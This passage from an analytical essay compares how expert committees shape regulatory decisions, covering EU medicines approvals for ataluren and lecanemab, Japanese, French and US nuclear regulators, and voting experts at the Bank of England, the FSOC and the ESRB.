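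The first of these failed, but its results hinted that boys whose walking was already declining might respond. In 2016 the committee asked for a second trial focused on them. EMA's *Translarna* notice reports that, among 185 such boys, the distance they could walk in six minutes fell over 72 weeks by about 82 metres with ataluren and 90 metres with a placebo. If the drug did nothing, a gap at least that large would still appear in about 36% of such trials.

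After two negative opinions, the Commission asked the committee to reconsider. EMA (2024) says the Commission wanted to know whether the data were comprehensive enough, and whether extra evidence from everyday treatment, including three recent publications, changed the conclusion. RTTNews' *PTC Therapeutics Says European Commission Returns Translarna Opinion To CHMP For Re-evaluation* instead relays the company's statement that the Commission had decided not to adopt the opinion. Institut de Myologie's *CHMP opinion still negative on the renewal of Translarna’s marketing authorisation* attributes the request to procedural irregularities.

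Both explanations are plausible. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against EMA in another company's case, partly over an expert's conflict of interest, so EMA convened a new group of neurology specialists for ataluren. EMA's later notices date the request to 24 May, but EMA had already announced it on 21 May (EMA, 2024).

The committee found little in the new material. One publication pooled trials it had already assessed, another measured how far 12 clinicians agreed about using the drug, and the third described a patient registry. The committee also heard from parents and neurologists. EMA's minutes for the June meeting (2024) and its *Minutes for the meeting on 14-17 October 2024* (2024) both record negative opinions by consensus, so no dissenting member gave the Commission a scientific argument to adopt.

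When the Commission finally followed the committee, it also pointed out that individual countries could still allow the drug's use (PTC Therapeutics, 2025). Two legal provisions permit this, according to the copy of the company's statement on Pipeline Review (2025). One lets doctors order an unauthorised medicine for a particular patient, and the other lets a country keep supplying people already on a withdrawn drug for a transitional period.

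Sending the opinion back delayed the outcome by about ten months without changing it. Families kept access in the meantime, and health systems that funded ataluren kept paying for a drug that had failed two confirmatory trials. Europe took more than ten years to revise its decision, but it still responded to new evidence better than the FDA did with eteplirsen, which stayed on sale after the deadline for its trial had passed.

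### Lecanemab: a narrower question, a different answer

Lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, clears amyloid from the brain, as aducanumab did. Its main trial gave 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease either the drug or a placebo for 18 months and scored their symptoms from 0 to 18, where higher is worse. EMA (2024) reports that scores rose by 1.21 points with lecanemab and 1.66 with placebo. In July 2024 the committee judged the 0.45-point difference too small to outweigh the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain.

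People with two copies of a gene variant called ApoE4 face the highest risk. Eisai, the applicant, proposed excluding them, which removed 274 patients from the analysis.

| | All patients | Without two-copy patients |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening with lecanemab | 1.21 points | 1.22 points |
| Worsening with placebo | 1.66 points | 1.75 points |
| Brain swelling with lecanemab | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| Small brain bleeds with lecanemab | 16.9% | 12.9% |

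In the narrower group, 1.3% of patients on placebo had swelling and 6.8% had small bleeds. If the excluded patients were split evenly between the two arms, the figures imply that about a third of the excluded patients who took lecanemab developed swelling. Most cases in the trial caused no symptoms, but some were serious.

In November the committee backed the drug for people with one copy or none. It required brain scans before treatment and before the fifth, seventh and fourteenth doses. It also required a controlled access programme and an EU-wide registry of patients.

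The Commission then asked whether new safety information since November changed the opinion, and whether the wording of the safety measures was clear enough for doctors. The committee replied that the opinion needed no update. It reached this view by consensus, according to a company statement in Medthority's *CHMP Reaffirms Lecanemab* (2025). EMA's public summary gives no vote count for the July refusal or the November reversal.

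The member states' officials were more divided. Alzheimer Europe's *After Appeal Committee “no opinion” on lecanemab* (2025) reports that they reached no qualified majority, which returned the decision to the Commission. The Commission authorised lecanemab eight days later, 152 days after the November opinion. The experts' opinion had in effect become the default when governments deadlocked. The expert committee has kept the drug under review since, and EMA's *Scientific conclusions and grounds for the variation to the terms* (2026) records a change to the authorisation after a review of safety reports up to July 2025.

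### Is there a value judgement inside the opinion?

Critics can argue that the committee decides how much risk is worth taking and presents its answer as science. A Commission official who weighed the same facts differently would then have to present that disagreement as scientific too. The problem was smaller in Pfizer's case, where the nutrition committee mainly estimated a hazard and the Council chose how much of it to tolerate. The medicines committee does both and sends the Commission a single conclusion about the balance of benefits and risks.

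Lecanemab is an example. Its estimated benefit rose only slightly, from 0.45 points in July to 0.53 in November. The committee judged that a benefit of about half a point did not justify a 12.6% chance of swelling but did justify an 8.9% chance. Excluding the people at greatest risk lowered the chance of swelling, but no trial can show that the acceptable limit lies between those two figures. The FDA set a different limit when it approved lecanemab in 2023 based on the same trial. It did not exclude people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene, though it warned of their higher risk.

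BioCentury's *Leqembi marks fifth disagreement between FDA and CHMP on neurology medicines* (2024) counted the July refusal as the committee's fifth rejection in several years of an FDA-approved drug for a neurodegenerative disease. Some of those disputes were about whether the drug worked at all, so the count reflects more than differences in values.

Ataluren is the harder case for the critics. Committee members could disagree about how much risk a boy with a fatal disease should be free to take and still agree that two trials had found no convincing effect. How much proof to demand is also partly a value choice. The committee accepted less proof in 2014, when there was no other authorised treatment, but by 2024 it had the results of the trials it had asked for.

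I think the objection is right about close calls on benefit and risk, but fairly weak where a drug has failed its trials. Publishing dissents helps only when someone dissents, so a better remedy would be for the committee to report its estimates separately from how it weighs them, and for the law to let the Commission depart from that weighing without a scientific rebuttal. The national exemptions for ataluren already do something similar by letting governments decide whether compassion justifies continued supply.

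### Few departures, and a coming reform

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the Commission departs from the committee, like the one that found the FDA following 88% of its panels' votes. The trade press treats it as rare. BioCentury's *Safety of Alzheimer’s therapy again under scrutiny at EMA’s CHMP* (2025) called the lecanemab questions "an uncommon move", and *Leqembi review stalls again at European regulator* (Moran, 2025) reported that the Commission routinely approves recommendations. A simple count would record both ataluren and lecanemab as agreement and leave out the months of delay.

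The Commission proposed a reform of EU medicines law in April 2023, and Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in December 2025. The proposal would shorten the standard assessment from 210 days to 180 and the Commission's stage from 67 days to 46. It would also keep only two of EMA's committees on human medicines, the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use and the drug safety committee, and move specialist work on children's medicines, rare diseases and advanced therapies to working groups.

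Patients' representatives are full members of some of the committees due to close. The European Patients' Forum, an alliance of patients' groups, warned that the EU could lose expertise built up over 25 years, and asked for patients to be systematically involved in the new groups. The Commission's proposal would also give patients and health professionals seats on the main committee. Patients would then help assess treatments for diseases they live with, though the Commission would still receive a single opinion.

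## Nuclear regulators whose experts decide

The European Commission nearly always adopts the medicines committee's opinion, but it still makes the legal decision. At some nuclear regulators, the experts make the legal decision themselves. Japan and France each have five commissioners, chosen for their technical knowledge, who make the binding decision on a reactor. In the United States, technically trained judges vote alongside a lawyer when someone contests a licence.

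### Japan before Fukushima

Until 2012 a Japanese company that wanted to build a reactor applied to the economy ministry, where the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency reviewed the design. The ministry then had to refer the application to the Nuclear Safety Commission, five experts whom the prime minister appointed with parliament's consent, who checked the agency's work and advised the minister. But the ministry that licensed reactors was also responsible for promoting nuclear power.

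On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactor cores melted. Japan's parliament appointed its own investigators under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician. In July 2012 they called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". They found that since 2006 both the agency and TEPCO, the plant's operator, had known that a tsunami reaching the plant's ground level could cause a total loss of power. The agency also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk, but gave it no specific instructions. The investigators concluded that the companies' greater knowledge had reversed the relationship between regulator and regulated.

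The expert advisers on the Nuclear Safety Commission did no better. The commission told the companies that they did not need to plan for a long loss of power, then asked them to write the justification for this rule. A deciding vote would not have helped, because the commission would presumably have voted for the same rule.

At least one adviser gave the right warning. In 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a geologist on a panel that advised the ministry, asked why TEPCO's earthquake review left out a huge tsunami that had struck the same coast in 869. The agency accepted TEPCO's interim report anyway.

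### Five commissioners and a fault

In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced both bodies. It has five commissioners, who serve five-year terms and decide by majority. The prime minister still appoints them with the Diet's consent, but the NRA is attached to the environment ministry, away from the officials who promote nuclear power. The commissioners both write and apply the safety standards.

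The commissioners of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority rarely split their vote. In February 2023 they voted 4–1 for new ageing rules that fitted the government's plan to let reactors run beyond 60 years. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, dissented, arguing that no new scientific finding made the change necessary. Another commissioner, who voted in favour, complained about having to meet an outside deadline. Commissioners with a binding vote can evidently still feel pressure from the government.

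The refusal to let Tsuruga 2 restart is better evidence of independence. The NRA's 2013 standards forbid reactor buildings above an active fault, meaning one that may have moved in about the last 120,000 to 130,000 years. World Nuclear News' *Tsuruga 2 non-compliant with safety standards, regulator rules* reports that an expert panel convened by the NRA concluded in 2013 and again in 2015 that such a fault lay under the reactor. The owner, Japan Atomic Power Company, disagreed and applied for a restart in November 2015.

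The argument was about the K fault, a small fault that geologists had found in a trench near the reactor. It moves when the much larger Urazoko fault next to it moves. The company needed to show either that the K fault had been still for long enough or that it stopped short of the reactor. The NRA suspended the review for two years because of problems with the company's documents (S&P Global, 2024). The reviewers also found the evidence itself inconsistent. One of their objections, recorded in the notes of a March 2024 meeting, was that the company described the K fault as one whose upper side had been pushed up, but in one cross-section part of it had slipped down (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2024).

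In July 2024 the review team reported that it could not rule out that the fault was active or that it ran under the reactor. The commissioners summoned the company's president, published a draft refusal for public comment and made it final on 13 November. The refusal was the first under the 2013 standards, and ABC News called it a setback for Japan's effort to restart more reactors.

The NRA's rule let the commissioners decide without an agreed model of the hazard. They only had to judge whether the company had ruled out movement of the fault, not estimate how often it moves or what a given shift would do to the building. This is a sensible way to handle deep uncertainty, but it is crude because it treats faults alike even when their chances of moving are very different. A fault that moves once in 120,000 years has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of moving during 40 years of operation, while one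 that moves every 5,000 years has about a 1 in 125 chance.

The Atomic Energy Society of Japan (2024), a professional body, said it understood the refusal as a judgement under the current rules. It wanted regulators to move towards estimating the risk from a fault shift of a given size and tracing how an accident would follow, but conceded that this would need more data and research. Until those estimates exist, the strict rule is probably the better choice. However, the commissioners chose the rule themselves, so no elected official decided how much fault risk Japan should accept.

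Opponents of nuclear power had the opposite complaint. Kamisawa, in *Denial of Approval to Restart due to Active Fault*, an article for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, thinks the judgement was sound but that the NRA could have reached it sooner. Kamisawa also finds it inconsistent that the NRA asked for no further protection for the about 630 tonnes of spent fuel still in storage pools at the site. The NRA relied on a 2013 assessment that did not consider a large earthquake on the Urazoko fault breaking up the ground. A danger serious enough to keep the reactor shut presumably matters for the pools too.

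The refusal came nine years after the application. The Japan Atomic Power Company (2024) said that it would apply again and that its president and a vice-president would give up half their pay for two months. It began new surveys of the site in September 2025.

### The Hamaoka data

The reviewers could see that the evidence was poor at Tsuruga, but they could not see this at Hamaoka, a plant on the Pacific coast. Its owner, Chubu Electric, applied between 2014 and 2015 for the reviews it needed to restart two reactors, and had to estimate the strongest shaking the site might suffer. In 2019 it told the NRA that it would calculate 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and use the one closest to the average. Adnkronos' *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud*, a Jiji Press story, reports that the NRA broadly accepted the resulting figure of 1,200 gal, about 1.2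 times the acceleration of gravity, in September 2023.

Chubu had asked a contractor to choose favourable data from more than 1,000 results, according to Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026). This could distort the answer substantially. If single estimates typically miss the right value by 30%, for example, the average of 20 random estimates will typically miss by about 7%. A thousand estimates make 50 such groups, and the lowest of the 50 averages will be about 15% too low. A reviewer who saw only that group would find nothing wrong, because every number in it is genuine.

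Nuclear Engineering International's *Hamaoka safety review suspended* reports that an outside source tipped off the NRA in February 2025. The NRA demanded documents, and Chubu admitted fraudulent activity that December. The company also collected and rewrote data after the NRA had begun its hearings, which affected 69 of the 225 sets under investigation.

An independent committee later found that staff had felt pressure from senior management to manipulate the data (World Nuclear News, *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units*, 2026). On 14 September 2026, Chubu's president announced that he and the chairperson would resign (AsiaOne, *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data*, 2026). The company formally withdrew its applications later that month.

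The commissioners' expertise did not protect them because they all relied on the same misleading information. Independently recalculating a sample of the waves might have helped. Once it had the tip, the NRA responded much better than its predecessors had. In 2000 an inspector who had worked for General Electric told the economy ministry that TEPCO was hiding damage at Fukushima. Officials gave TEPCO the inspector's name and let the company inspect itself. In 2026 the NRA did its own inspection of Chubu and published the findings.

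Courts provide another outside check. In December 2020 the Osaka District Court annulled the NRA's approval of two reactors at Ohi because the commissioners had not considered whether to add a margin for the scatter in earthquake data. The government appealed, and the approval stayed in force during the appeal. Judges can find a missing step like this in a regulator's reasoning without estimating the shaking themselves, even when they lack the expertise to judge the science.

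### France merges its experts with its decision-makers

In France, the Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN) used to assess the risks, and a separate organisation, the Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN), made the decisions. ASN had five commissioners on single six-year terms. The President of the Republic chose three of them, and the presidents of the two chambers of parliament chose one each.

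The electricity company EDF would submit a file, ASN would put questions to IRSN, and IRSN would reply with a technical opinion, which it normally published. ASN could also consult standing groups of outside experts before its commissioners decided. The Sénat, the upper house, noted in its summary of the merger bill that the two bodies consulted each other constantly and that the system had an international reputation for quality, independence and openness.

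Faulty welds at the Flamanville 3 reactor illustrate what the split between advice and decision could do. EDF wanted to show by analysis that eight hard-to-reach welds were safe enough to leave. IRSN and a standing expert group advised repair, and ASN required it in June 2019. The repairs added years to an already very late project, but EDF could not easily dismiss the decision as the work of one overcautious official, because two expert bodies had already reached the same view.

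Early in 2023 the government unexpectedly proposed to merge the two organisations. Parliament first rejected the merger, then approved it in a law of 21 May 2024. The merged body, the Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority (ASNR), began work on 1 January 2025. The Assemblée nationale (2024), the lower house, heard that the new authority would bring together 1,600 IRSN employees and 500 ASN officials.

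The main argument for the merger was workload. France plans new reactors and wants to run its old ones for longer, and several companies are proposing small reactors there. A single body can plan its reviews together without passing each file back and forth. The arrangement is also common elsewhere. The American NRC does most of its technical review in-house, and the Japanese NRA absorbed its technical support organisation in 2014.

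Opponents replied that the people who assess a risk should not work for those who decide what to do about it. The CGT's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN*, a trade union paper, made this one of its principles. In a merged body, a manager could soften an awkward appraisal before anyone outside sees it. In an opinion posted by the union federation FNEE-CGT (2023), France's nuclear transparency committee also objected to letting the new authority set the terms for publishing its own experts' results. The ANCCLI (2024), which represents the local information committees around nuclear sites, proposed a commission to check that the authority's internal rules met transparency standards.

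The opponents' argument about publication is stronger than their argument about independence. IRSN answered to several ministries and the government appointed its head, so being separate from ASN did not make it independent of the state. But the separation did provide a second public document, which let outsiders see where ASN's decision departed from IRSN's appraisal.

Parliament kept some of this. The bill on the Sénat's website requires the authority to distinguish the person responsible for an appraisal from the person responsible for making the decision or proposing one to the commissioners. The authority's internal rules set the details. Under the law as Ineris (2024) reproduces it, the commissioners hold the authority's powers, except those reserved for its president or sanctions committee, and may delegate some of them.

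The authority must also present its internal rules to OPECST, parliament's office for assessing science and technology. The Sénat added this duty over the government's reservations, the Assemblée removed it, and a joint committee restored it. ASN said the standing expert groups would continue. These safeguards separate two people who work for the same organisation. The separation has some value, but it depends on the internal rules, which later commissioners could amend.

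There is little evidence so far on how the merged body performs. The ASNR (2026) report on its first year records the regulations that put the merger into effect. In July 2025 the commissioners set conditions for running EDF's twenty 1,300-megawatt reactors beyond 40 years, so the merger did not stop decisions. But much of the appraisal behind that decision was done before the merger. A fair test would compare the periods before and after 2025 on how often published appraisals disagree with final decisions and how soon the public can read the appraisals. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

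### American licensing boards

Outsiders can comment on drafts but otherwise have little part in the technical votes of the Japanese and French commissioners. American licensing boards, which Congress authorised in 1962, exist to hear outsiders. Each board has three judges. One must know how to run a legal hearing, and the other two have technical or other qualifications that suit the dispute, such as expertise in nuclear engineering or geology.

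A contested case starts when a neighbour, a state or a campaign group asks for a hearing. The challenger must show that the licence could harm it, and must file a specific objection, called a contention, with enough support to show a real dispute. The board decides which contentions to admit, takes evidence from the challenger, the applicant and the NRC's staff, and rules by majority. The technical judges vote on the ruling, which covers only the disputed points. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners, who can reverse the ruling, and after that to a federal court.

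Boards have occasionally refused licences. In January 1984 one denied an operating licence for the Byron plant in Illinois because the utility had not shown that its contractors' work was sound. The refusal made the utility produce the missing evidence, and the board approved the licence that October after an appeal, more inspections and another hearing.

When a company proposed a store for spent nuclear fuel in a Utah valley, the state argued that one of the air force jets that flew over the valley thousands of times a year might crash into the storage casks. In 2003 an NRC board put the chance of a crash at more than four in a million a year, above the agency's limit of one in a million, and ruled against the company. The company then argued that most crashes would not break a cask open, and in 2005 the board accepted this by two votes to one. Peter Lam, a nuclear engineer on the board,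 dissented because he did not trust the analysis.

The public could read both the estimate and an expert's reasons for doubting it, which a decision signed by a single official would not have provided. The process was also very slow. The company applied in 1997, received its licence in 2006, and never built the store.

Delay is the main complaint about the boards. Executive Order 14300, which cut back the reactor safeguards committee's work, also directed the NRC to complete licensing decisions within 12 to 18 months. Contested cases had generally taken much longer, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC proposed new hearing rules in March 2026 and announced the final version on 30 October. The rules should take effect in early December.

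| | Before | Under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Legal and technical judges | No change proposed |
| When the hearing starts | After NRC staff finish their technical review | As soon as practicable after the board admits a contention |
| How long it takes | Often years | About a year in most cases, six months in the simplest |
| Who may ask for one | Anyone who shows possible harm and a specific dispute | Largely the same in the proposal |

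The timings come from Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), which carries the NRC's announcement. When the NRC proposed the rule, it said that judges from the existing panel would keep presiding. The law firm Pillsbury found that the proposal barely changed the tests for getting a hearing but greatly tightened the deadlines. The proposal also reduced the parties' duties to disclose documents to one another.

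If a hearing is held early, a board that finds a flaw can get it fixed more cheaply because the staff are still reviewing the design, and the applicant does not have to wait for the review to end before the hearing begins. But the challenger now has to argue before the staff's safety evaluation is complete, with less access to documents. A small group that relies on that evaluation to find weak points will be worse off than a state government with its own engineers.

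The NRC has made a similar change to its uncontested hearings. The Atomic Energy Act requires one for each new reactor, and these used to come near the end of the review. A policy the NRC announced in June 2026 moves them to the early stages, when they can inform the public but there is no finished safety case to examine. The agency also dropped its requirement for specific environmental findings at these hearings, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) explains. It had adopted that requirement after losing a court case in 1971.

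With the reactor safeguards committee also reviewing less, contested hearings will be one of the few places where independent experts question an applicant in public about matters the NRC considers routine. But a board's technical judges can vote only on objections that someone has the money and knowledge to bring, so they have no vote on an uncontested licence.

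## Experts with votes on financial stability and interest rates

In Japan and France, the experts who decide on reactors replaced officials. The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, instead puts outside experts and its own officials on the same committees, where both vote on decisions. The Treasury, the British finance ministry, sends a representative who can speak but not vote. At drug and reactor regulators, officials usually vote and outside experts advise.

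### Two committees

The Monetary Policy Committee sets Bank Rate, the interest rate that influences borrowing costs across the British economy. It aims to meet the 2% inflation target that the government sets. The Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, such as a build-up of risky loans. It can direct the regulators of banks and markets to act on these threats, and it decides how much extra capital banks must hold for a downturn.

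The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Committee* lists nine members, four of them from outside the Bank. The Financial Policy Committee has thirteen members, according to the Bank's *Liz Oakes appointed and Carolyn Wilkins reappointed to the Financial Policy Committee*, but one of them represents the Treasury.

| | Monetary Policy Committee | Financial Policy Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 9 | 12 |
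| Bank officials | 5 | 6 |
| Outside experts | 4 | 5 |
| Other voting member | None | Head of the Financial Conduct Authority |
| Outsiders' terms | Three years, at most twice | Three years, at most twice |
| How it decides | Majority vote | Consensus if possible, otherwise majority vote |
| What it publishes | Each member's vote and reasons | A record of the discussion, usually without names |

The Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, chooses the outsiders. For the interest-rate committee, the law's *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998) requires the Chancellor to pick people with relevant knowledge or experience, and *Schedule 3 Monetary Policy Committee* (1998) bars ministers and civil servants. The Bank can dismiss members only with the Chancellor's consent, and only for long absence, bankruptcy, or being unable or unfit to do the job. A Chancellor who dislikes a member's votes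 therefore has to wait until the term ends, and can then choose whether to reappoint that member.

The rules for the Financial Policy Committee keep the Treasury further from its decisions. Under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, the chair must disregard the Treasury representative's view when judging whether members agree. The committee also needs at least one external member present for a quorum.

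Both committees answer to Parliament. The House of Commons Treasury Committee questions their members in public and holds hearings on appointments, though it cannot veto appointments. The Treasury has a reserve power to direct the Bank on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, with Parliament's approval, but no government has used it.

### A disagreement in public

In 2026 war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, and the Bank of England's interest-rate committee had to judge whether the increase would spread to wages and other prices. The Bank's *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026) reports that six members voted in July to keep the rate at 3.75% and wait for evidence. Three wanted 4%, partly because they thought that raising the rate unnecessarily would do less harm than failing to act on a real danger. The Bank's economists had prepared a central projection, a worse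 scenario and a milder one. Two external members judged these differently. Alan Taylor expected something between the central projection and the milder scenario, while Megan Greene thought it very uncertain which of the three was most likely.

The committee held the rate again in September, also by 6–3. It then learned that inflation had risen from 3.1% in August to 3.5% in September, and energy prices climbed further. On 5 November it raised the rate to 4% by 8–1, with Catherine Mann, an external member, voting for 4.25% (Financial News, *Bank of England lifts Bank Rate to 4%*, 2026). It was the first increase since 2023 (Popowicz, *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*, 2026).

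The committee acted much as a regulator should under deep uncertainty. Its members could not agree on a model of how energy prices would spread, but they published their reasons under their names and changed their decision within months. The Bank of England first published named reasons in November 2025, after a 5–4 vote (Central Banking's *Bailey switches sides as BoE holds at 4% in 5–4 decision*). Before that, readers could see how each member had voted but had to infer most of the individual reasoning from speeches and group summaries.

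### Do outsiders vote differently?

The five officials on the interest-rate committee can outvote the four outsiders, so the outsiders affect the result only when the officials disagree. The officials disagreed in November 2025, when they voted 3–2 to hold the rate, and in July 2026, when they voted 4–1 to hold. The outsiders, whom the Chancellor appoints, split 2–2 both times, so they clearly do not vote as a group.

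Officials vote with the majority more often than outside experts do. Moneyfacts (2025) quotes a commentator's count that officials had opposed the majority only five times in 100 votes since November 2021. This is partly because the five officials form a majority whenever they all vote the same way. The economist Tony Yates has suggested adding enough outsiders to outvote them.

In *Insiders versus Outsiders in Monetary Policy-Making*, Besley, Meads and Surico (2007) tested whether the two groups react differently to the same news. Besley was an outside member of the committee at the time. They used 971 votes by 19 members at 122 meetings between 1997 and 2007. For each member, they estimated a rule linking the preferred interest rate to the member's previous vote and to the Bank's forecasts of inflation two years ahead and spare capacity one year ahead. In one version, an inflation forecast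 one percentage point higher raised the average member's preferred rate by about a quarter of a point at that meeting.

Members differed in the level of rates they preferred and in how closely they stuck to their previous vote. But outsiders and officials did not differ significantly in how they reacted to the forecasts. Former academics and people who had worked at the Treasury did not differ much from other members either. With only 19 members, the estimates for individuals were imprecise, so a moderate difference between the groups could have gone unnoticed.

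*The Policy Choices and Reaction Functions of Bank of England MPC Members* concludes, by contrast, that outsiders do react differently to forecasts. It also repeats the well-established findings that officials choose higher rates, vote together more often and are on the winning side more often, and argues that the committee's design favours them. The studies agree that members differ but disagree on how much of the difference comes from being an outsider.

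Outsiders' different votes are useful only if the outsiders have relevant knowledge. *What Do Outside Experts Bring To A Committee?* measures members' information by how often they vote against conventional wisdom, defined as the average expectation of market economists. On that measure, the outsiders had information that the officials lacked. But a natural experiment suggested that they may also have exaggerated their expertise to win a second term. Some of the same researchers have found more expertise among members with a background in central banking, so the outsiders' advantage is not settled.

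Combining named votes with renewable terms gives outside experts an incentive to exaggerate their disagreement with officials. The Chancellor has little reason to reappoint an outsider who always agrees with the officials, and dissenting makes a member look independent. A single longer term, like the six years that France gave its nuclear commissioners, would remove this incentive while keeping the votes public.

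### Groups against individuals

Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, ran two experiments with students at Princeton to study whether a committee sets policy better than one well-informed person. Blinder had been vice chair of the US Federal Reserve.

In one experiment, students watched a computer draw balls from an urn that began half red and half blue, and had to notice when the mix shifted to 70% of one colour. Waiting and guessing wrong both lowered their score. Drawing seven blue balls out of ten is only about 2.3 times as likely after a shift to blue as before it, so a careful player could not quickly be sure. In the other experiment, students set the interest rate in a simulated economy and lost points when inflation or unemployment strayed from target. They played both games alone and in groups of five.

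The published version, *Are two heads better than one?*, reports that groups decided no more slowly than individuals and did better on average in both games. Whether groups decided by majority or unanimously made no difference. Copying the group's average, median or best player could not explain the results, so interaction probably helped. Gerlach describes a similar experiment by Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, in which groups that discussed the interest rate did better than groups that only voted on it. American drug panels seem to have discussed the evidence more widely once members had to vote simultaneously.

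For a follow-up, Morgan recruited 200 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in macroeconomics (Newswise's *Study suggests role of chief economist may be inflated*) and assigned them to groups of four or eight. Blinder and Morgan found in *Leadership in Groups* that the larger groups did very slightly better than the smaller ones. The jury theorem predicts a bigger gain if members' errors are independent, but players who watch the same economy share much of their evidence. Groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one.

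These results support having a committee instead of a single governor. They are much weaker evidence about who should sit on it, since every player was a student with similar training. The players also had a score to maximise and an economy that followed fixed equations. A real committee has to choose its model, and its members may disagree about how much unemployment is worth accepting to bring inflation down.

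### One insurance expert among ten voters

The US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010, after the financial crisis. It has ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it; the heads of eight federal regulators, including the Federal Reserve; and one independent member with insurance expertise. States regulate insurers, so the Council might otherwise have no voter who knew the industry well. The President nominates the insurance expert and the Senate confirms the choice.

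The Council can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability. Designating a company requires the votes of two thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, so the Secretary, a politician, can block a designation alone but the insurance expert cannot.

MetLife, the largest life insurer in the United States, learned in July 2013 that it was under consideration for designation. Over the next year or so, staff met its representatives 12 times, according to the U.S. Treasury. In September 2014 the Financial Stability Oversight Council voted 9–0 to propose a designation, with S. Roy Woodall, the insurance expert and a former Kentucky regulator, voting "present" (Insurance Journal (2014)). The final vote, on 18 December (minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2014)),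 was nine to one, with Woodall the only vote against (R Street Institute's *Big SIFI news*).

Woodall thought the Council had relied on implausible scenarios and misunderstood both insurance and the way states deal with a failing insurer. He also wanted it to regulate risky activities wherever they occurred instead of singling out companies, as MetLife told the court when it sued. Adam Hamm, who represented state insurance regulators on the Council and had no vote, also wrote a dissent. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 114-58* reprints both dissents, along with earlier ones about the insurer Prudential by Woodall and a state regulator other than Hamm.

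The main dispute was over whether the Council had to consider how likely MetLife was to fall into distress. The legal scholar Macey (2015) told Congress that the Council had refused to consider whether its scenarios were even remotely likely. The Council replied that the statute set no standard of likelihood, so it could assume that MetLife was in distress and assess the consequences.

The Council had a reasonable point, because nobody has good data on how often giant insurers collapse, but much of the decision still depends on that probability. Suppose a collapse would cost the economy $500 billion, and supervision would halve the chance of one but cost $100 million a year. If the chance without supervision is 1 in 1,000 a year, supervision is worth $250 million a year, but if it is 1 in 10,000, supervision is worth only $25 million a year, which is less than it costs.

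In *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington set aside the Council's designation of MetLife. The Council had said in its guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, and she held that it had dropped this step without admitting or explaining the change. She also found that it had not properly estimated the losses MetLife's failure would cause and had refused to consider what designation would cost the company.

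The ruling agreed with Woodall's dissent only in part. Collyer and Woodall both objected that the Council had assumed the distress it should have examined, but Collyer relied on the legal rule that an agency must follow its own guidance or explain why it has changed it. A judge can enforce that rule without deciding which scenarios are plausible. The argument about cost came from MetLife, which had told the Council that it might break itself up if designated. Woodall's preference for regulating activities played no part in Collyer's reasons for setting the decision aside.

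Woodall's vote did not change the Council's decision. His written dissent was probably more useful to MetLife, as was the dissent of Hamm, who had no vote. The right to put an objection on the record in enough detail for a court or a legislator to use seems to have helped. A witness before the Senate Banking Committee instead proposed giving the insurance expert's views special weight. That would have strengthened the seat, but it would also have given one person great influence over the industry in which such experts tend to have spent their careers.

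The government dropped its appeal in January 2018. In 2019 the Council adopted guidance that gave priority to regulating risky activities over designating individual companies. The guidance also required the Council to assess the likelihood of a company's financial distress and the cost of designation before designating it, which was close to what Woodall and MetLife had wanted. The Council withdrew the guidance in 2023. Both changes followed a change of party in the White House, which suggests that the other voting members' politics mattered more than anything the Council had learned about insurers.

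### Scientists who vote on Europe's warnings

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which the EU also set up after the crisis, watches for threats to the whole financial system. Its General Board has 37 votes, and most belong to the governors of national central banks. The European Commission and the heads of the three EU financial agencies also vote, as do the chair and two vice-chairs of the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee. The committee's current chair, Thorsten Beck, is a finance professor. Representatives of national supervisors attend but cannot vote, according to the ESRB.

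The ESRB's *Advisory Scientific Committee* describes a panel of 15 experts and the chair of the board's technical committee. Under a reform that took effect at the end of 2019, the board's steering committee proposes the experts and the General Board approves them for renewable four-year terms (European Parliament's *European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)*). The central bankers therefore approve the scientists who vote alongside them. In Britain, by contrast, someone who does not sit on the committee appoints its outside members.

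The scientists' three votes out of 37 will rarely decide anything, particularly since the board needs two thirds of the votes cast to adopt a recommendation. They have full votes, but only on which warnings and recommendations to issue, because the board cannot give orders. The seats probably matter more for access, because the scientists hear the governors' discussion and can challenge it before the board settles on its wording.

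### Why finance lets experts vote

Interest rates are unusually well suited to an expert vote. Elected politicians set a numerical inflation target, which settles much of the debate over how much inflation is acceptable. The committee meets about eight times a year, and official statisticians publish inflation figures every month, so anyone can see whether it is meeting the target. The Federal Reserve's similar role may help explain why the US Supreme Court has treated the Fed as an exception in disputes over a president's power to dismiss regulators.

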